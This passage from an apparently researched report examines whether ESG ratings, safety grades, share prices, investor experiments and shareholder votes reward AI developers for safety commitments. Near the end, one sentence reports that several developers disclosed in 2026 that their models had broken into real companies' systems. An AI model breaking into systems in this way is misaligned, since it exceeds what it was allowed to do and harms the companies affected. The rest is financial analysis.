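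Safety failures can still lower the rating. In the same illustration, MSCI starts from a practices score of 9.0 and subtracts 1.3 points for controversies. A developer whose model caused a public scandal could lose points that way, but one that prevented a scandal by delaying a release would gain nothing. MSCI also takes its information on practices from public disclosures, and companies choose much of what they disclose about model testing.

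Even if MSCI counts some safety work, its letter rating also covers emissions, staff, data security and governance, so any one topic has limited weight. Ratings can also change because the formula does. MSCI estimated during its 2025 consultation that its revised model could change 9.5% of fund ratings without any change in company behavior.

SpaceX's rating rested on significant governance risks and severe controversies, with a governance score of 3.2 out of 10 and a controversy score of 1. Musk replied that "electric rockets are impossible", which addresses emissions rather than governance or controversies. *MSCI's SpaceX Rating Discredits the ESG Cartel* (Mendenhall, 2026) used the case to attack ESG ratings in general. *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores* (Eco-Business) cautions more mildly that one agency's low rating is influential but not universally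 shared.

### A specialist grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes grades that do cover AI safety. Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades leading developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the grades are meant to put reputational pressure on companies, to offset competition that may reward profit over safety.

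Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing score of 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

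MSCI and the institute therefore both put Musk's company near the bottom, but this is weak evidence that an ESG rating can substitute for a safety grade. MSCI rated a business that also builds rockets and runs satellites, while the institute graded only its AI work. Another developer with an independent board, good data protection and few scandals could earn a high ESG rating while releasing models with little testing.

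The iShares fund's exclusions and the Future of Life Institute's safety index also respond to different news. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. None of the fund's exclusions would apply to a company for doing that. The reviewers in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also objected to developers' growing military work. The fund excludes makers of controversial weapons, but that category would not normally include a company that supplies AI models to an army.

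The index grades policies and disclosures along with technical testing, and eWeek notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute also has a position in the debate, although outside experts do the grading. An investor who wanted to reward safety would still learn more from these grades than from an ESG letter rating, because they at least separate one AI developer from another on safety.

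No large fund or asset owner appears to screen AI developers on safety, not even Norway's sovereign wealth fund or the church and public pension funds that joined earlier divestment campaigns. If the three index funds in the table excluded companies that fail the institute's grading, they would have to avoid SpaceX, which ESG funds already do. If they also sold their Meta shares because it ranks below Alphabet and Anthropic, they would sell about $1.4 billion of stock, a tiny fraction of Meta.

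## Share prices when firms make, miss or drop promises

ESG funds change their holdings slowly, but share prices can react to a promise within a day. Economists have run event studies on thousands of news stories about companies' conduct, including some about promises much like a safety commitment.

### Good news and bad news

Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, collected 2,116 news events about 745 US companies from 2001 to 2007. Analysts at the rating firm KLD had rated each event as good or bad for the company's customers, staff, neighbours or environment. Shares had an average abnormal return of −0.88% over the 11 trading days around the 1,542 bad events. Around the 574 good events, the average was not significantly different from zero over 11 days and was −0.47% over 21 days, which is only marginally significant.

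Preventing a bad event may cost a company more than the event itself, so the fall in share price after bad news does not prove that good conduct is profitable. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance each year of news that lowers its value by 0.88%. A precaution that halves the chance saves shareholders about 0.09% of the company's value a year. For the $100 share, that is 9 cents, or 3% of the $3 dividend. A precaution that costs more than this makes shareholders worse off.

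Other researchers have found gains from good news. Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, searched the *Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009 for stories about companies and the environment. The average two-day abnormal return was +0.84% for 117 stories about helpful conduct and −0.65% for 156 about harmful conduct. The gain shrank from 1.19% in the 1980s to 0.68% in the 2000s, while the loss grew from 0.42% (not statistically significant) to 1.12%. Flammer argues that as care for the environment became normal, investors rewarded it less and punished harmful conduct more.

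More recent data also show a larger reaction to bad news. Mirova's *ESG News Sentiment and Stock Price Reactions* describes a study by Gregor Dorfleitner and Rongxin Zhang of 84,835 news items from 2019 to 2021. Abnormal returns on the day of the news averaged +0.31% for good news and −0.75% for bad. But good news made up 44% of the items and bad news only 5%, so bad news may move prices more just because investors expect it less.

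By contrast, *Which Corporate ESG News Does the Market React To?* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) found that prices reacted only to financially material news, and more to good news than to bad. The study covered 109,014 days of news about 3,109 companies and identified material news using a standard list of the issues likely to affect profits in each industry. *ESG News and Stock Returns* (LeCompte) reports a gain of 0.60% on days with at least three items of good material news.

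| Study | News | Window | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flammer | Environment, 1980–2009 | 2 days | +0.84% | −0.65% |
| Krüger | All responsibility issues except governance, 2001–2007 | 11 days | Not significant | −0.88% |
| Serafeim and Yoon | Financially material issues, 2010–2018 | 1 day | +0.60% on days with several items | Smaller reaction than to good news |
| Dorfleitner and Zhang | Sustainability, 2019–2021 | 1 day | +0.31% | −0.75% |

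Bad news lowers share prices fairly consistently, while the effect of good news varies a lot between studies. This is partly because the news comes from different sources. Serafeim and Yoon, according to LeCompte, used reports from analysts, journalists, campaigners and regulators but excluded companies' statements about themselves, so the good news in their study had already convinced an outsider. A safety commitment is the company's own statement, and investors have less reason to react until an auditor or regulator confirms it.

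A company's record also matters. Good environmental news raised share prices by about 1.1% over 21 days at companies with a known environmental problem and lowered them by 2.5% at companies without one. Krüger suggests that a polluter avoids future costs by cleaning up, whereas managers of a clean company that spends even more may be buying themselves a good reputation with shareholders' money. After he adjusted for company size, the difference between the two groups was significant, but the 2.5% loss no longer was. Flammer also found larger gains at companies with worse records, though this result was only marginally significant. A careless AI developer might therefore gain more from a new commitment than a careful developer would.

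All these studies depend on which stories journalists and analysts pick up. If a sharp fall in the share price makes a story newsworthy, the average reaction to bad news will look too large. Krüger compared daily returns in the weeks before KLD sent its clients good and bad stories and found little difference. But his estimate of 0.88% over 11 days is only 0.08% a day, which is too small to see in a share that often moves 1% or 2% a day. The check would probably miss a modest bias.

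### Promises that shareholders vote for

Companies may make promises when they expect to do well, so a promise and a rising share price could have the same cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying close shareholder votes, a method also used for one of the greenium estimates.

In a second paper, *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2013), Flammer applied this idea to 2,729 social and environmental proposals from 1997 to 2012. On the day of the meeting, the abnormal return was 0.92 percentage points higher when a proposal narrowly passed than when it narrowly failed. The votes are not binding, and companies carried out only about 52% of the proposals. Dividing 0.92 by 0.52 gives an estimated gain of about 1.77% from a proposal that the company carries out.

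The result rests on very few votes, since three-quarters of the proposals won less than 20% support and only 61 came within five percentage points of the threshold. If a share typically moves 2% a day, the difference in average daily return between two groups of about 30 companies has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Flammer's method also uses votes that were not close, which makes the estimate more precise but requires an assumption about how returns vary with the level of support.

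Berkovitch, King and Valentini (2026), in *Does CSR Improve Financial Performance?*, reran this analysis and two related ones, then added more years of data and applied each company's own rules for passing a proposal. They found no consistent evidence that investors revalue companies in either direction. They also object that earlier studies treated a simple majority as a pass, but Flammer did adjust for companies with stricter requirements. The small number of close votes is a more serious problem for her result.

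A promise might also affect rivals' share prices. Cao, Liang and Zhan's *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* found that rivals adopted similar practices after a proposal narrowly passed, and that rivals' returns were lower around the vote. But Berkovitch and colleagues also retested an earlier finding that rivals lose value, and it did not hold up. If the effect were reliable, a safety commitment by one AI developer could lower its competitors' share prices, perhaps because investors expected them to have to match it.

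Inclusion in a sustainability index, another form of public approval, has little effect on share prices. *Do investors actually value sustainability indices?* (2019) cites a study by Hawn and colleagues that found at most a limited reaction when companies joined or left a prominent index. Berk and van Binsbergen found a similar result for FTSE4Good.

### Announcing a climate target

A corporate emissions target with a deadline is the closest well-studied parallel to an AI safety commitment. It is usually voluntary, the company sets the terms, and outsiders rely heavily on the company's own reports.

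Jiang, Kim and Lu searched headlines from 2006 to 2023 with the help of a language model and found 2,417 announcements of emissions targets. Their paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), reports an average abnormal return of −0.235% over five days, or a loss of about 24 cents on a $100 share. Only 53.5% of the reactions were negative. The average loss also depends on the period measured. Counting from ten days before the announcement, it was 0.09% by the fifth day after it and 0.27% by the tenth.

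Investors reacted more negatively to targets they had more reason to believe. Share prices fell about 0.6 percentage points more at companies that paid an outside firm to check their emissions figures, and almost 0.5 points more at companies with a longer history of publishing emissions. Falls were also larger for more ambitious targets and for companies with higher environmental ratings. The ratings result fits the earlier finding that companies with clean records gain less from good news.

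Investors seem to have judged fairly well which companies were sincere. Jiang and colleagues matched each company that set a target with three similar companies that had not. Emissions per dollar of revenue fell significantly only at the companies whose shares had reacted worst. Similarly, a fall in an AI developer's share price after a safety commitment could mean that investors believed the commitment and expected it to cost money.

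The average loss probably understates what a target costs a typical company, because companies that would lose the most can avoid setting one, and investors may have already expected some of the targets that were announced. The loss was 0.33% among the companies that seemed least likely to announce a target, judging by their size, emissions and other traits, and a statistically insignificant 0.08% among those that seemed most likely to.

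The timing of announcements also makes their effect on share prices harder to isolate. Jiang and colleagues dropped 524 announcements, about 18% of the total, because they came within five days of an earnings report. The rest were concentrated in a few years, with 780 in 2021 alone, when investors' views of green companies were changing quickly. Fifteen companies announced targets on Earth Day 2021, so any climate news that day would have affected all of them.

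Companies might accept a lower share price because the benefits of a promise come later. When US regulators moved towards requiring climate disclosures, share prices generally fell, but they fell less at companies that already had climate targets. The targets gave these companies some protection against a new rule, but that protection loses value when regulators change course, as they have since done.

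Executives' pay may also give them a reason to make and keep promises. Companies that tied it to environmental or social goals were more likely to announce emissions targets. Among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, only those with such pay went on to cut emissions significantly. A board that wanted an AI safety commitment to survive a fall in the share price could tie executives' pay to it.

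### Missed and vanished targets

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, also followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) reported meeting the target and 88 (8%) reported missing it. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning the target without saying whether they had met it.

The airline Finnair was one of the companies whose targets vanished. When 2020 arrived, its financial statements did not mention the old goal, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new goals for 2025 and 2045. Some companies replaced an old target with a more demanding one, so a vanished target was not always missed. But among the silent companies whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from emissions data,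 63% would have missed their targets. If that rate held for all 320, about 290 companies in total, or 28% of the sample, fell short, more than three times as many as the reports show.

Journalists covered only three of the 88 reported failures and none of the targets that disappeared. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. All twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had met their targets.

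Share prices did not react significantly to missed targets when investors received the companies' survey answers, when the companies published their sustainability reports or when the press covered the result. Missing a target also did not lead to significantly worse press, lower environmental ratings or more shareholder proposals. The one exception was that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that missed easy targets. The companies' press coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets, although their share prices had not moved significantly. Companies that missed their targets therefore kept the benefit of announcing them.

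The absence of a price reaction is weaker evidence than the absence of press coverage. If a company's three-day return varies by about 3 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the average for 88 companies has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a 0.3% fall in price would be hard to detect. Investors also received the survey answers on a single day, 11 October 2021, so comparing companies that met their targets with those that missed them is more informative than the average return that day.

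Two failures that made headlines give limited evidence of whether investors would have punished the others had they known. Over the 12 trading days around the news, the abnormal return was −5.8% at the food company Kraft Heinz and −4.2% at the delivery company FedEx, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Jiang and colleagues treat these as case studies. The two falls could be chance, since a share whose own daily movements are around 1.5% will often move 5% in 12 days without any particular news.

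The press seems to have learned of the failures from the companies' own reports, since all three companies it covered had admitted them there. A company that admits a failure therefore risks more than one that says nothing.

### Retreating in the open

The retailer Tractor Supply set an emissions target in 2021 and announced in 2024, under public pressure, that it was dropping it. Its shares had an abnormal return of −0.77% over three days when it set the target. If investors had reversed that judgement, the shares should have risen on the day the company dropped the target, but a public campaign against the company was also affecting the price.

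The oil company BP shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a weakened promise on a share price. Jiang and colleagues cite BP and Shell as companies whose shareholders pressed them to weaken their climate targets. On 7 February 2023, BP said it would cut oil and gas output by 25% by 2030, instead of its earlier target of 40%. Its shares rose about 8% that day, while the London market rose less than 1%. But BP also reported a record annual profit and raised its dividend that morning, and the oil price rose about 3%.

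In February 2025 BP went further and moved investment from low-carbon energy back to oil and gas. More than two weeks earlier, its shares had risen about 7% in a day on news that the activist fund Elliott had bought a stake, probably because investors expected Elliott to demand such a change. An event study of BP's announcement would miss that rise. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole rise to the retreat, because investors also expected Elliott to push for lower costs and asset sales.

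Share price reactions to banks leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance are hard to interpret. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, and the other five of the six largest US banks had left by 7 January 2025. Investors could see the later departures coming, and bank shares were already moving with expectations about the new Trump administration. Leaving also had little effect on the banks' profits, because the alliance's targets were voluntary.

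### When the harm happens

Accidents move share prices far more than promises do. BP's shares stood at $59.50 when its well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out in April 2010. They fell to $28.90 by the end of June and recovered to only about $44 by the end of the year. According to Flammer, BP had spent about $22 billion on cleanup and compensation by 2012 and had agreed to a settlement that could cost another $7.8 billion.

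Exxon's shares fell much less after its tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989, slipping from $44.50 to $41.75 in April and returning to their earlier level by June. Flammer takes the contrast as a sign that investors had become less tolerant of environmental harm, while accepting that BP's spill was larger and the companies differed. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that investors expected BP to pay far more. The share prices are also not adjusted for movements in the stock market or the price of oil.

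Aviation provides a larger sample. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal crashes of US airlines from 1960 to 1985 and found that the airline lost about 1% of its market value on average, much less than the total harm to society. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault. Manufacturers can lose more, because one fault can ground every aircraft of the same type. Boeing's shares fell about 11% in the two trading days after the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019.

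Whether rivals' shares also fall depends on whom investors and governments blame. Robert Bowen, Richard Castanias and Lane Daley (1983) found that other utilities' shares fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, especially those of companies with nuclear plants. Within days of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, and shares in the German utilities that owned them fell. When one airline's poor maintenance causes a crash, governments have no similar reason to restrict other airlines.

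An accident at an AI developer might help its rivals gain customers if investors saw it as one company's carelessness, but restrictions on the whole industry would lower the rivals' value too.

The growth formula implies that a promise that credibly halved a 0.2% yearly chance of ruin would raise the share price by about 3%, more than ten times the size of the average fall after a firm sets a climate target. Investors would have to believe that the danger was real and that the promise reduced it, and they can't check either from a company's announcement.

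### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers receive more press attention than most of the companies that missed a climate target, and only a few developers are large enough to matter. An abandoned safety promise is therefore likely to be noticed, as the coverage of developers' weakened pause commitments shows. In this respect AI developers are more like FedEx than like the 85 companies whose failures went unreported.

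Unlike climate targets, many safety commitments include neither a number nor a year. A promise to delay a model if it becomes too dangerous takes effect only when the company decides that the model is too dangerous. If the company decides otherwise, or rewrites the promise first, there may be no date on which investors learn that the promise was broken. An outside auditor could create such a date by publishing a finding, if the audit covers the promise itself.

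Safety commitments may also matter more to profits than most of the news in these studies. If a company's main business is AI, holding back its best model for several months directly affects sales, and Serafeim and Yoon's results imply that this kind of news moves prices. The climate evidence suggests that the price would fall further if investors thought the developer would really hold the model back. There are far fewer events for testing whether listed AI companies' shares have behaved this way.

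## What investors say and how they vote

Share prices alone do not show whether investors approve of a safety commitment or just expect it to raise profits. Experimenters can separate the two motives by keeping a share's payout the same and changing only how the company behaves.

### Paying for a company's conduct

In *The moral preferences of investors* (2025), Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues auctioned shares in imaginary companies to 832 people recruited online. Each participant had $2 to spend, and the researchers set aside another $1 for a charity that the participant chose. A neutral company paid all its profit, between 50 cents and $1, to the shareholder. A generous company gave 10 to 50 cents of its profit to the charity, and a harmful one took 10 to 50 cents from the charity and paid it to the shareholder. Participants entered a bid, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who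 had bid more bought the share at that price. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding exactly what the share is worth to them.

In the main version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. Bids still rose by 37 cents for each dollar the company gave, although someone who cared only about the charity would have ignored the donation when bidding. Participants were not paying full attention, since they bid only 61 cents more for each extra dollar of dividend. Dividing 0.37 by 0.61, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that an attentive participant would value a dollar for charity at about 61 cents (the match with the dividend figure is a coincidence). Bids changed roughly in proportion to the amount the charity gained or lost.

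In another version, the charity's funds changed only if the participant bought the share. Bids rose by 55 cents per dollar in this version, compared with 37 in the first, but the difference is not statistically significant. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that investors want to own virtuous companies and care little whether their purchase changes anything. However, the standard errors allow a true difference between −5 and +41 cents, so the experiment cannot rule out a substantial concern for impact. College graduates came closest to showing this concern, with bids rising by 55 cents in this version and 33 in the first.

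The results support the models in which investors simply enjoy holding some shares more than others. The size of the effect is harder to apply to real markets. It did not change when the stakes were multiplied by five, but participants were still bidding only a few dollars. Pedersen estimates that share prices reflect a cost of $4 per tonne of carbon, when the harm is about $43, which implies that real investors charge companies about 9 cents per dollar of harm.

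### Ten times the impact for almost the same price

Bonnefon's participants could compare a donation with its price because both were in dollars, but investors cannot make that comparison for an AI safety commitment or for most green funds. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) offered members of a Dutch investors' association two funds with the same risk and past return, one of which also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers invested €1,000 of real money according to the choices of each of ten randomly drawn investors and paid them its value a year later.

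The 97 investors who could save half a tonne were willing to pay an average of €42.49 in extra fees. The 99 who could save five tonnes were willing to pay €48.78, which is not significantly more. The investors estimated that saving a tonne costs about €99. By that estimate, they offered roughly a fair price for the small saving and a tenth of a fair price for the large one.

Inattention does not explain investors' insensitivity to the amount of carbon, because 95% could recall the exact figure afterwards. When Heeb and colleagues varied the funds' past returns instead, a tenfold difference raised the extra fee from €12.82 to €121.22. A separate group of 125 wealthy people who specialised in impact investing was just as insensitive to the amount of carbon.

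Investors who saw two green funds side by side paid 28% more for the one that saved ten times as much. But when the researchers cut both savings by a factor of ten, the amounts investors paid barely changed. Investors seem to look for the best option on offer. If they judged AI developers the same way, the top company in a safety ranking would get most of the reward even if every company ranked was doing badly.

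Retail investors also overestimate the climate impact of their green investments. In a survey reported in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025), the median retail investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of one person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert said 2%, and the most common expert answer was zero. Some of the money people offer in experiments may therefore depend on this overestimate.

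### What savers say and what they own

The fund company Vanguard surveys its American clients every two months and can match their answers to their accounts. *Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2,000 responses from each of 16 rounds between June 2021 and December 2023. When asked for the most important reason to buy ESG investments, 24% of respondents chose ethics, 22% protection against climate risk and 6% higher returns, while 48% saw no reason.

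Only 3.4% owned any ESG fund. About half of these owners gave ethics as their main reason, which implies that roughly 7% of the people with ethical motives had bought one.

Expectations of lower returns explain part of the gap. On average, clients expected ESG shares to return 2.1 percentage points a year less than the market over ten years, a far larger shortfall than most greenium estimates imply. Among clients with ethical motives, only 11% of those who expected ESG shares to beat the market by more than half a point a year owned an ESG fund, compared with 4% of those who expected them to trail it by more than half a point.

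The study probably understates how many investors act on their values. Vanguard offers few ESG funds, its clients own somewhat fewer of them than other Americans do, and Giglio and colleagues did not count people who avoid particular companies' shares. Still, people can name a good reason for something without acting on it. If opinions about AI led to purchases at the same rate, and a quarter of savers in a poll favoured careful developers, fewer than 2% of savers would buy a fund that favoured them.

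### What professional investors say about AI

Just Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans on corporate conduct, surveyed about 100 institutional investors in April 2026. About half were portfolio managers or directors, and most of the rest were analysts. According to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 56% of the investors thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, on safety. So did 59% of the general public, while 54% of corporate leaders thought up to 5% was enough.

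Safety was also the investors' most common worry. In April, 62% gave it one of the top three scores on a ten-point scale, up from 50% in January. Just Capital attributes the rise to a run of alarming news, including Anthropic's announcement two weeks earlier of a model it considered too dangerous to release. But with about 100 people in each round, a 12-point change can easily arise by chance, and the April figure matched the one from late 2025.

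These answers are weak evidence about AI developers' shares. Just Capital asked about companies in general, so respondents may have been thinking of banks and retailers. Among safety threats, investors worried most about misinformation and malicious use, and less about loss of control over AI systems. Only 46% of the investors put shareholder returns among the three best uses of AI profits. Fund managers earn their living from those returns, so some may have given the answer that sounded most responsible.

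The proxy adviser ISS recommends how funds should vote at shareholder meetings. In its *2025 Global Benchmark Policy Survey* (2025), 58% of 158 investors thought it was timely to expect companies that use AI heavily to assess the risks under an international framework. Of the 57 respondents who were not investors, 84% called this premature. Nearly all the investors wanted boards to publish how they oversee AI, at least where AI matters to the business.

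Only 19% of investors told ISS that public disclosure was a strong sign that a board understood AI, and 69% said that disclosure alone did not necessarily show it. Investors would presumably have the same doubts about a safety commitment that consists of a published policy.

Answers to questions about AI governance often come from people who don't buy the shares. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) drew on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors. Most roundtable participants came from stewardship teams, the staff who vote and talk to companies. Their concern about AI could affect a fund's votes without changing how much it would pay for a share. Neither Just Capital nor ISS asked investors how much return they would give up for a safer developer.

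### AI on the ballot

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask the board for a report or a change of policy, and the board may ignore the result even if a majority votes in favour. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, ISS's main rival.

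Average support fell, but the proposals also changed, so the fall does not prove that shareholders lost interest. Support hardly changed for requests that shareholders voted on in both 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main AI proposals from those two years. The figures for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, and the rest come from Glass Lewis.

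| What the proposal asked for | Company | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, estimated without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the data used to train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 12.2% | Up to 38% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | – | 9.3% | Up to 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet | – | 3.7% | Up to 12% |
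| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | – | 1.5% | Up to 5% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.3% | Up to 23% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% | No insider shares with extra votes |

The last column matters because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. At Alphabet, these shares are 6.9% of the total but carry 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet does not publish results by type of share, so the vendor assumed that every ten-vote share voted with the board and subtracted them. The vendor calls this method conservative, but the result is an upper limit on outside support, which would be lower if some of those shares had not voted or had backed the proposal. Subtracting only the votes of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gives outside support of about 31% for the data proposal instead of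 38%.

Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta. Holders of about 92% of the voting power took part in the 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI*. If he voted against the data proposal, the 10.2% support it received was about 30% of the votes cast by other shareholders.

Support reached similar levels at companies without controlling founders. In 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft backed a request for a report on AI training data, and 37.5% at Apple backed one for a report on the company's use of AI. At the same Microsoft meeting, shareholders also rejected a request for a report on the risks of developing weapons.

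None of the proposals in the table asked a company to test its models for dangerous abilities or to delay a release. A shareholder might support the proposal for a report on training data because she fears copyright lawsuits. That proposal's sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, is a conservative advocacy group. The Alphabet proposal on board oversight came closest to a safety commitment but won only 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet's board replied that it had created a risk committee in October 2025, which may have satisfied some shareholders. Glass Lewis suggests investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

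### The largest voters

A few institutions decide how much support any proposal gets. In the 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which has published expectations on responsible AI, voted for the Apple proposal, as did the British manager Legal & General. Support from investors like these can bring a proposal to a third of the votes, but not to a majority while the biggest American index managers oppose it.

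Proxy advisers have become less supportive too. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) explains that ISS would judge requests for reports on climate risk, emissions, human rights and several other topics case by case in 2026. *ISS Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes this as a pullback from blanket support. Votes differ sharply depending on ISS's advice, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), but ISS and the funds may independently reach the same view of a weak proposal.

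Fewer proposals now reach the ballot. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission largely stopped ruling on whether companies could exclude proposals. Submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals, and none went to a vote. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve, and four went to a vote anyway. Support figures for 2026 therefore cover only the proposals that companies did not keep off the ballot.

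### When a proposal barely passes

A nonbinding vote could still change what investors think of a company. *In Search of the Causal Greenium* used option prices to estimate that, in close votes on environmental proposals, passing a proposal lowers expected returns by about 7.2% over one year and 9.6% over two. The result held when the study excluded votes that social or governance proposals might have affected.

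If these figures are percentage points, the company's share price should jump by nearly 10%, far more than the 0.92 points Flammer found in close votes. They are more likely to be proportional falls, such as from 8% to about 7.4% over one year.

Even that fall is more than twice the 25 basis points that Eskildsen and colleagues found for one standard deviation of greenness in 2024. A non-binding request is unlikely to make a company that much greener. Part of the fall may instead reflect lower perceived risk, since researchers usually infer expected returns from how much option traders expect a share's price to fluctuate. If a company looked less exposed to new environmental rules after the vote, its estimated return would fall even if investors' taste for green shares had not changed.

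*The Regulation of Shareholder Democracy* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and colleagues, 2026) found that shares of heavy emitters had an abnormal return of −1.6% when an unexpected change in the Securities and Exchange Commission's guidance let shareholders bring more climate proposals to a vote. These companies then spent more time dealing with the proposals' sponsors, but the researchers found no evidence that they cut emissions, promised to cut them or invested more in clean technology. Distracted managers could account for some of the loss, but the estimated cost of the distraction was too small to explain all of it. Investors may also have feared expensive concessions that the companies never made.

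Researchers cannot yet run the close-vote test on AI. No environmental proposal won a majority in 2025 or 2026, and AI proposals at the large developers are even further from a majority. At Amazon, support for the data-centre proposal would have to almost triple for it to pass. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders can defeat any proposal by themselves.

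## Listed AI companies: do prices reflect AI risk?

Shareholder votes reveal little about what investors would pay for a safer company, but market prices might reveal more. Economists have looked for signs of AI risk in share returns and government bond interest rates, and the press has reported how developers' shares moved when safety news came out.

### Shares that react to news about AI risk

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether shares that react to news about a type of AI risk earn different returns from shares that don't. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for ones containing both an AI term, such as "chatbot", and a word for risk, such as "threat". The search found 7,787 articles, and their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

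A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, found 18 recurring subjects in these articles. Shen read the 20 most typical articles on each subject and dropped four subjects because fewer than five of the 20 were about harm from AI. Shen then compared the wording of the other 14 with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists seven types of AI risk. Four types matched at least one subject: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and harm to society and the environment. Discrimination, harm from the way people interact with AI, and failures of AI systems themselves matched none.

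For each of the four types, Shen measured the amount of coverage each day and subtracted the amount expected from recent coverage. The remainder is the day's surprise, which serves as a risk factor just as the market's movement does. A share that tends to rise when coverage is unexpectedly heavy has a positive sensitivity to that type of news. At the end of each month, Shen sorted US shares into five groups by their sensitivity over the previous three months and recorded their returns in the following month.

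Only the misinformation factor predicted returns. After adjustment for known risk factors, the fifth of shares most sensitive to it returned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points a month more than the least sensitive fifth, or 6 to 7 points a year. That is seven or eight times the gap of 0.82 points a year that Eskildsen and colleagues found between the greenest and brownest thirds of companies. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43 points a month and not statistically significant.

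The sorting was also very noisy. In the month after Shen formed the groups, the difference in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups was only about 5% of its initial size, so most of the apparent differences between shares were due to chance. A second test, which used individual shares instead of groups, gave stronger evidence of a premium. The premium was positive and significant in all 30 versions of the test, and a smaller set of tests also found it in the years before ChatGPT. But the 30 versions reuse the same returns, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would provide.

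### A premium for unclear rules

The factor that predicted returns has a misleading name, "misinformation". It comes from a single subject, whose articles are mostly about elections, government policy and AI regulation. Its peaks coincide with the EU AI Act, US executive orders on AI, the international Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments.

Shen reads a surge of such news as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when government policy is uncertain, so investors want extra return for holding them. The most sensitive companies also tend to expand faster, which fits this reading, because a company investing heavily has more to lose from an unexpected rule.

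This premium is for policy uncertainty, and it does not reward safer companies. A company can be sensitive to AI policy news without developing AI, and technology companies were not significantly more sensitive than others. The premium also raises the cost of capital for companies that carry it. If voluntary safety commitments make the rules clearer, every company sensitive to AI policy news benefits, including those that made no commitments.

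Shen could not test whether investors price system safety, because no subject in the articles was close enough to the catalogue's definition. The lack of a system safety factor therefore does not show that investors ignore it. Shen had also expected system failures to matter less for returns, because so far they have mostly affected single companies. The articles end in December 2025, before several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real companies' systems.

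### Interest rates around model releases

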